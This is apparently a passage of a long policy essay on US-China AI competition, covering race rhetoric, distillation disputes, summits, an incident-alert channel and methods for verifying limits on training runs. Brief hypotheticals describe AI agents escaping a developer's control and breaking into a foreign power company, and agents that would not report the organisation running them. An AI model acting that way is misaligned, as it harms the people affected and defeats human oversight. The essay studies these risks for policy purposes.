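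Chinese companies have still stayed close to the frontier. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. In June 2026, David Sacks estimated the American lead at six to nine months. So the claim that China isn't racing to AGI is well supported for its government but much less so for its companies, which could reach AGI soon after American companies do, even without a national plan.

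### The dispute over copying

Part of the argument about China's progress concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax did this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web.

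Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported in November. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. Opening thousands of accounts under false pretences is harder to defend. American companies also learn from Chinese ones. After R1 appeared, Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's methods.

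If the American official is right, the case for racing is weaker in one respect, because a rival that progresses mainly by copying will speed up when the leader does. The United States could develop AI faster without getting much further ahead, and it would do better to stop the copying. But if distillation is only one of several factors, Chinese developers could keep advancing even if American companies blocked it completely.

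### Is there a finish line?

The space race ended when Americans walked on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition has no such endpoint, because each advance spreads. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the much smaller OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Customers also switch easily between models, so the first company to build a better one may not keep its market.

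Some technological leads last. Rivals have failed for decades to match American stealth aircraft or the most advanced chip-printing machines, because these depend on factories, capital and manufacturing skill that nobody can get from a research paper. AI falls between these technologies and ones that are easy to copy, because rivals can learn its ideas easily but have trouble getting the chips.

The best argument that the race has a finish line is recursive self-improvement. *Nuclear fallacy*, an article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that the first country with AGI will have a nearly endless monopoly. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China.

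A simple example shows what this depends on. Suppose a rival is six months behind and reaches every stage exactly six months after the leader. At month 0 the leader's AI doubles the speed of its research. The table measures the lead in months of progress at the old pace:

| Month | Lead if research speed doubles once | Lead if it doubles again every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 |
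| 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 18 | 12 | 48 |

If AI doubles the speed of development only once, the lead stops growing as soon as the rival's AI begins to help in the same way. If the speed keeps doubling, the two sides soon have very different abilities, even though the rival is still only six months behind in calendar time. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier pace is consistent with a first doubling, but it isn't evidence of whether more will follow. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent further doublings.

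Even a 48-month lead would not end the competition by itself. The leader would have to use that lead to stop its rival, which Arbel and Tokson say would mean conquering the rival, destroying its capacity for AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Officials who say America must win should explain whether they mean this. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in one kind of model becomes military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

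### A race with one runner

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that the discovery could lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had taken over in Czechoslovakia. Germany had some of the world's best physicists and soon had a uranium programme, so the fear of a German bomb was reasonable.

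Early in 1942, however, the German army concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. The United States did not know this and greatly expanded its own project that year. An American intelligence team did not find convincing evidence of this until November 1944, in papers captured in Strasbourg.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. He later recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat left on Christmas Eve 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its bomb program. In his account, the colleagues who stayed most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. The project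 tested its first bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

Two lessons carry over to AI. A country can sincerely believe it is in a race for years after its rival has dropped out, and people who join a project because of a rival may stay for other reasons once the rival has gone. The United States never used its lead to stop the Soviet programme, so the American nuclear monopoly ended with the Soviet test of 1949.

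The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails in other ways. The Allies could only guess at what German physicists were doing, but anyone can test the models Chinese companies release and see that China is still competing. The Manhattan Project also belonged to one government, which could have closed it, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would keep competing with one another even if China gave up on AI.

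### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets were also far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1958 US intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which would operate many of the American missiles built in response, gave some of the highest estimates of Soviet numbers. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

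By September 1961 satellite photographs had helped bring the estimate of Soviet launchers down to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably four. The United States was well ahead, but it went on to deploy 1,000 missiles of one type alone. Khrushchev placed missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the Soviet Union's real inferiority.

American politicians made the comparison with Sputnik again in January 2025, when Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling DeepSeek's R1 model a "Sputnik moment" for AI (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). The missile gap is a good reason to check who supplies an alarming estimate and what they would gain if others believed it. Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI, where much of the lobbying comes from an industry with privileged information and an interest in competition.

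Americans may again be mistaken in thinking that a rival is ahead. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was. But this time officials say the opposite. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes China as "trailing substantially" in another clip that Brookings replays. The Chinese challenge is also much more real than the missile gap was, since Chinese companies have released capable models rather than just boasting about them. However, tests of released models can't show what a company has kept private, and a sudden AI breakthrough could matter more than a gradual missile buildup.

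### What race talk achieves

Supporters of race language can argue that it gets results. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In 2021 a national commission warned that China's progress should concern all Americans and asked for more research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chip-making tools. The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls the next year, and the Pentagon's AI budget request grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Fear of Chinese spies also gives companies a strong reason to protect their model weights.

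However, lobbyists also use the language of a race to oppose safety rules. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". In its submission for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times while asking for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules. In 2017 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer recounts. One official concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

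*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that describing AI development as an arms race weakens domestic rules and reduces international efforts to unenforceable statements of principle. The US record is more mixed. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his stated reason was that it regulated models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, despite advertisements with the line "we can't let China get the upper hand". California then passed SB 53.

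Calling AI development a race may also create one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished between the dangers of race rhetoric, of an actual race, and of someone winning it. Rhetoric alone can encourage people to neglect safety and treat possible partners as enemies. Liu and Widder describe how such rhetoric can reinforce itself. American export controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip for China, DeepSeek trained a good model on it, and American officials cited the result as a reason for tighter controls. Chinese state media took the same events as proof that the blockade had failed and that China must innovate alone.

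Even proposals to slow down now look like moves in the race. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, cites Chinese experts who said that Americans who want to slow AI and those who want to continue share the aim of containing China. Samm Sacks reports that when the US Action Plan appeared during a Shanghai conference in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that its opening line about a race for dominance made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

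### Does the word change people's minds?

The closest experiment is several years old. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the design, everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then answered the questions straight away, while the others first read one of three short articles, assigned at random:

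- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- An arms race could increase that risk, and AI should benefit all of humanity.

All participants then rated their agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. The nationalist article and the one about humanity made no clear difference. The article that dealt only with the risk of war reduced support for military investment. The chapter on the experiment puts the drop at 27%, but the report's summary calls it slight. Many participants supported both policies, and agreement with one was almost unrelated to agreement with the other.

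The experiment included no questions about safety rules for developers. It also can't show the effect of the word "race", because the comparison group had also read that an arms race was beginning. No published experiment appears to have compared support for safety rules between people who did and did not encounter race language.

Polls offer indirect evidence. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important for their country to lead in AI, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. But *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that when Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters in April to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. A 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, found 50% in favour of using America's advantage to enforce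 safety restrictions and testing, against 23% who wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China, as reported in Time. The wording of such questions can affect the answers a good deal.

Most voters in these polls still want rules after hearing the race argument. If race language weakens regulation, it probably does so mainly by influencing officials and legislators, whom these studies did not survey.

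### Other ways to describe it

Each of the main alternatives also leaves something out:

| Description | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Rivals watch each other and fear falling behind | The danger they share, and doubt about a finish line |
| Ordinary industrial competition | Leads change hands and rivals copy one another | Military uses, and accidents nobody could reverse |
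| Shared hazard | An AI out of control could harm every country | Real rivalry, and deliberate misuse by states |
| Joint project | Partners have less reason to cut corners | No such project exists at the frontier |

Arbel and Tokson prefer something close to the second, in which the United States competes to offer the safest and most reliable AI as well as the most capable. This would suit most commercial uses. Chinese writers often favour the third. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at a Beijing university, argues that governments should manage shared risks separately from their competition over AI capabilities.

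Rivals have worked together against a shared danger before. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox in 1958, the United States became a major supporter, and the last natural case occurred in 1977, while the Cold War was still under way. But during the campaign, the Soviet Union was secretly producing smallpox as a weapon. Describing a danger as shared can help governments work together on it, but it doesn't help them verify that the other side is being honest.

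Calling AI a joint project would be misleading today, though it might become accurate if governments built one. For now, the evidence best fits a race among a few companies, most of them American, to build a technology that could harm both the United States and China, amid a broader rivalry between the two countries. Someone who accepts that description can still ask Congress to protect model weights from Chinese spies. They can point to what a thief could do with the weights, without claiming that whoever builds AGI first will win forever.

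## Can rival states agree and check each other?

To slow their AI rivalry together, the United States and China would have to agree on terms and then check whether the other side was keeping to them. In 2026 they made a little progress on agreeing and almost none on checking.

### Four summits

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and three more have followed.

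| Summit | Main text | Who signed | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None of the countries attending |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Promised to work out which frontier risks would be severe | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Called for inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain |
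| New Delhi, February 2026 | Called for wide access to AI, through voluntary projects | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China | None of the leading AI powers |

More countries signed as the commitments in the texts became weaker. The Bletchley declaration was mainly about dangers, while the New Delhi one was mostly about access and economic growth. None of the four texts is legally binding, limits what developers may build, or provides a way to check what the signatories do.

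In Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government, by contrast, complained that the statement said too little about national security and how governance would work in practice.

Signing a declaration doesn't show much willingness either. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration in the same week that Michael Kratsios, the head of its delegation, said the country totally rejected global governance of AI. At a conference on military AI in Spain that month, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

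### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the United States and China could achieve more together than a summit of 80 countries. Officials from both met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had helped make AI a matter for practical talks, but DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new dialogue channels uncertain. Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning an official AI dialogue. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the dialogue because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Governments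 have a reason to hide an interest in safety if they expect it to look like weakness.

Expectations were low before Xi's visit to Washington in September. China's foreign ministry had just dismissed Amodei's essay on pacing as fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times objected to the essay's proposals for holding China back. Samm Sacks, quoted in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), said a formal agreement might be "near impossible", but that Trump and Xi only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI endangered both countries.

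On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). By the end of the visit on 25 September, the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to set up a communication channel for incidents (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*). According to China's account, Xi told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

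*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, but the American one says "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI". The White House had said that both sides agreed to use Trump's term. This difference hardly matters, but conflicting official versions of a rule on inspections would cause serious trouble.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. Rivals can share testing methods without much trust, because each can try a method on its own models and doesn't have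 to believe the other's results. But some methods are too sensitive to share, because a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. The next day Bessent announced an understanding about military AI. He said both that humans would be involved in any military decision that AI makes and that AI would not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The second version is weaker because it would allow a drone to choose its own target in a minor skirmish. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding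 will work.

The understanding covers more than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, but it would be very hard to check. From outside, a strike that an officer approved looks the same as one that software ordered, and an army could remove the approval step with a software update. The understanding also doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

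In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said progress has been slow because the United States and China, though both want to avoid a catastrophe, have also declared AI valuable for global competition. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

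### What counts as an incident

When the incident channel was announced, it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it or what the two sides would tell each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Suppose an American company loses control of a few hundred AI agents, and some of them break into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might think the US government had attacked them. A quick call from Washington could prevent a dangerous mistake, but a government that had ordered the attack would make the same call. Chinese officials would therefore need evidence, such as the agents' activity records, which the American company might not want to share.

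Earlier agreements were more specific. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It lists the facilities it covers and the facts a country must report, including the time, the place and the expected release of radioactive material.

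An AI version could require an alert when a model is running outside its developer's control, when agents have entered a foreign system, or when someone has stolen the weights of a model with dangerous abilities. Each alert raises problems. For example, a rival would learn from an alert about stolen weights that they were in circulation, and an alert about a new hacking technique might reveal it before anyone had fixed the flaw it used.

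A government also can't pass on what it doesn't know, so it could not have told the other country about the Hugging Face break-in while OpenAI was still tracing it. The channel would work much better if both governments required developers to report such incidents to them within hours. It also depends on the other side answering. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

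### What a cheat would have to hide

Sharing warnings requires little checking, but a limit on training would require a lot. Consider a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's main duties begin:

1. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds.
2. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ in that time.
3. Dividing 10²⁶ by 3.5 × 10²¹ gives about 29,000 chips.

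Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, can sustain roughly that speed in practice, which is about 40% of its theoretical maximum. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, according to AsiaOne. It has more memory than the H100 but calculates at the same speed, so a Chinese developer would also need about 29,000 H200s.

Nvidia's more recent B200 chip can theoretically perform up to about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that rate, or 9 × 10¹⁴, the same run takes about 13,000 chips. A developer that did most of the work in less precise arithmetic, as DeepSeek did for V3, could need only about half as many.

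With cooling, 29,000 H100s use roughly 40 megawatts, about as much electricity as 30,000 American homes. A site like that is difficult to hide, but hiding becomes easier as training methods improve. If researchers keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability threefold each year, the same model will need far fewer chips:

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100 or H200 chips | B200 chips |
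|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 13,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 4,300 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 480 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 160 |

After four years, a little over two of Nvidia's 72-chip racks would be enough. A cheater could also use a third as many chips by taking 300 days instead of 100.

Training used to require chips to be close together because they exchange results constantly. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips worked separately for long stretches and communicated 500 times less. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a model on machines on three continents. That run took about 6 × 10²² operations, well under a thousandth of 10²⁶, so it doesn't show that a hidden frontier run would work. But if the method works at that scale, a cheat could spread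 29,000 chips over 100 sites, each with 290 chips and a power supply of about 0.4 megawatts. Satellites would probably miss sites that small. However, the cheat would have to buy equipment for 100 buildings and keep everyone who worked in them quiet.

### Counting the chips

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, though some would need years of preparation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to monitor large-scale AI work. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people.

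Inspectors could start by recording each chip's serial number at TSMC's factories. Buyers would then report where they installed each chip, and inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If a country had secretly moved 2% of its registered chips, inspectors who asked to see 150 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, whether the country had 100,000 chips or a million.

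Unregistered chips are the larger problem. Companies have already sold millions of AI chips, and any attempt to trace them would miss some. If a country owned four million and inspectors missed 1% of them, the missing 40,000 could do the 10²⁶ run. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. China also makes its own chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind, but a country that cheats can make up for slower chips by using more of them.

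A trusted server could also help verify a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install.

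Location checks alarm the countries whose chips they would track. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained features that would allow the chips to be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that they did. China would probably accept only a system whose designs both sides had inspected. Counting the chips in one country would also miss any that its companies rent abroad. The new US restrictions on overseas data centres are meant to cover rented chips, but an agreement would need cloud companies everywhere to identify their large customers.

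### Declaring and inspecting data centres

Governments would next list their large data centres, with each site's location, chips and power supply. Other countries could check the list against satellite photographs, electricity records and equipment sales. The research group Epoch AI already tracks large American data centres using satellite images and building permits. A 40-megawatt site is harder to pick out among factories, since an aluminium smelter can use ten times as much power.

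Inspectors would then visit, count the racks, check serial numbers and leave seals and cameras behind. Companies fear that inspectors would also learn their secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, handles a similar fear with "managed access". A factory may cover equipment, log off its computers and offer inspectors a random selection of rooms, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show that it isn't breaking the treaty. Data centres could use much the same rules. The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but no member used that right in the treaty's first 25 years, and such a right does little if governments find it too provocative to use.

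### Checking a computation without seeing it

An inspector standing beside a row of chips can't tell whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check in a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after an earlier DeepMind model. Later researchers have developed the idea, and a version of it could work like this:

1. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data and code it used.
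2. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file. The fingerprint doesn't reveal what is in the file, but any later change to the file would produce a different one.
3. Devices on the network cables, or in the chips, record fingerprints of what the chips actually sent or stored.
4. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, and a small computer that both sides trust repeats the training for those intervals inside the data centre.
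5. The computer reports only whether the results match. The model, data and code never leave the building.

Suppose a developer divides its training run into 10,000 intervals and falsifies 3% of them. Inspectors who repeat 100 intervals chosen at random have a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified interval, using about 1% of the compute of the whole run. They would have to repeat many more to catch a developer that falsified only a handful.

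Both sides must still trust the small computer, so they may have to supply parts of it each or choose the parts at random from a large batch. Honest results also differ slightly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) addresses part of this problem by comparing a model's answers with those of a trusted copy that uses the same random settings. The method needed only 300 tokens, or fragments of words, to detect that someone had substituted a cruder, compressed version of the model. It checks models in use rather than in training.

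Security features built into chips would be more convenient than separate devices, but today's features can't reliably resist tampering by the chip's owner. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company revealed an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they could fake the evidence that work was running in a protected mode on Nvidia's chips. A government would have far more money and time.

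Pacing agreements pose a further problem because much of the recent acceleration comes from agents doing AI research, and a data centre running those agents looks very much like one running agents for a bank. To enforce a limit on automated research, inspectors would need to know something about what the agents were working on, which is more intrusive than counting the operations used in training.

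### Whistleblowers and spies

A secret project needs people who know how to run it, and those people can reveal it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed much of what satellites had missed. An AI agreement could protect and reward people who report a breach, and let inspectors interview engineers in private. In 2002 the UN Security Council authorised inspectors to interview Iraqi scientists abroad and to bring their families out with them, because people are unlikely to talk if their relatives may suffer.

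Whistleblowing may become a weaker check as AI improves. When AI agents do most of the work on a project, fewer people need to know about it, and the agents might not report the organization running them.

Intelligence agencies would keep watching regardless of what the treaty said. They can look for undeclared sites, which inspectors of declared sites never see. But a government that learns something from a spy may be unable to prove it without exposing the spy.

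No single method has to be very good. If six independent methods each had a 30% chance of catching a breach, at least one would catch it 88% of the time. Using all six would also produce more false alarms than using one. If each method gave a false alarm in one year out of 20, at least one would do so in about a quarter of years.

States could use some of these methods much sooner than others:

| Method | What it can reveal | When states could use it |
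|---|---|---|
| Satellites, power records and spies | Large sites, declared or not | Now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Now for whistleblowers, while interviews need an agreement |
| Chip registers and spot checks | Missing chips | Soon after an agreement, mainly for new chips |
| Site visits, seals and cameras | Whether a site matches its declaration | Soon after an agreement |
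| Network devices and repeated calculations | Whether the declared work is what the chips did | After more development, and testing by both sides |
| Security built into chips | Where a chip is and what it is running | In years, since designers must strengthen it and owners must replace old chips |

Governments could therefore check compliance with a rough limit on very large training runs fairly soon if they agreed to let inspectors in. A precise limit on automated research would take much longer to verify, and Bessent's account of the dialogue didn't mention developing verification tools together. American and Chinese engineers could start testing network devices now, since either country would want them ready before signing anything.

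### Missiles and germs

The Cold War shows that bitter rivals can inspect each other. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union relied mainly on satellites to check their nuclear agreements, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, they went much further by letting each other's inspectors watch as they destroyed a total of 2,692 missiles.

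American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. The factory made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. The inspectors could X-ray a missile inside its container, which showed enough to tell the two apart without revealing the whole design. Under New START, a later treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid what they looked like. The methods proposed for AI follow the same principle of letting a rival confirm one fact while learning very little else.

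But cutting up a missile destroys it, while a developer that deletes a dangerous model may have kept a copy on a pocket-sized drive. Missiles also have no civilian use, and the two sides already had years of practice counting them.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging comparison, because it prohibits developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's role in 1992. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would endanger commercial and defence secrets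 without catching cheats.

Biological weapons are hard to inspect for because a laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon with much of the same equipment, and can do either in a small building. Frontier AI already poses the first problem, since the same chips can do permitted or prohibited work. It doesn't yet pose the second, because training a frontier model still takes thousands of chips. As that number falls, prohibited AI work will become harder to find, as biological weapons work is now. An inspection system that starts in 2027 would therefore have an easier job than one that starts in 2031, and could use the years between to learn which sites and people to watch.

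### After a breach

In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied the breach until 1989, when it admitted it and agreed to dismantle the radar. The US had treated the radar as an obstacle to further arms agreements, and no court had ordered its removal. The delay did little harm because the unfinished radar posed no threat.

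Training a prohibited AI model could take 100 days. If inspectors became suspicious on day 40 and the two governments then argued for two months, the training would finish before they reached a decision. An AI agreement would therefore have to set out the first steps in advance. For example, the accused country might have to freeze work at the site within a day and admit inspectors within a week, even if it denied wrongdoing. If it refused, the other country could suspend its own limits and stop supplying chips. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would go as far as allowing sabotage or bombing.

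Automatic penalties can help deter cheating. In the race models, a country that sees no risk of catastrophe scores 4 points if both sides pace, 4.5 if it secretly races alone, and 3.5 if the other side finds out at once and races too. Cheating raises its expected score only if the chance of discovery is below 50%. If discovery also brought sanctions that took away one more point, that threshold would fall to 25%. A heavier penalty therefore allows inspectors to be less reliable, but only if the other side would really impose it.

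It is doubtful that other states could enforce an agreement against a great power. In the early 1990s, international inspectors found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it declared, and reported the case to the UN Security Council. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. To prevent such delays in enforcement, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a "snapback", which let any major party to the deal bring back UN sanctions without facing a veto. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. If the accused country were China or the United States, it could also retaliate. After China tightened its controls on rare-earth exports in October 2025, China and the United States reached a trade truce within three weeks.

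Some researchers suggest building the penalty into the chips, which would stop working unless someone renewed a digital licence every few weeks. This would allow a fast response to violations, but China is unlikely to run its economy on chips that Washington could switch off. Requiring both governments to license every chip in both countries would be fairer, but either government could then shut down the other's banks and hospitals by refusing to renew the licences.
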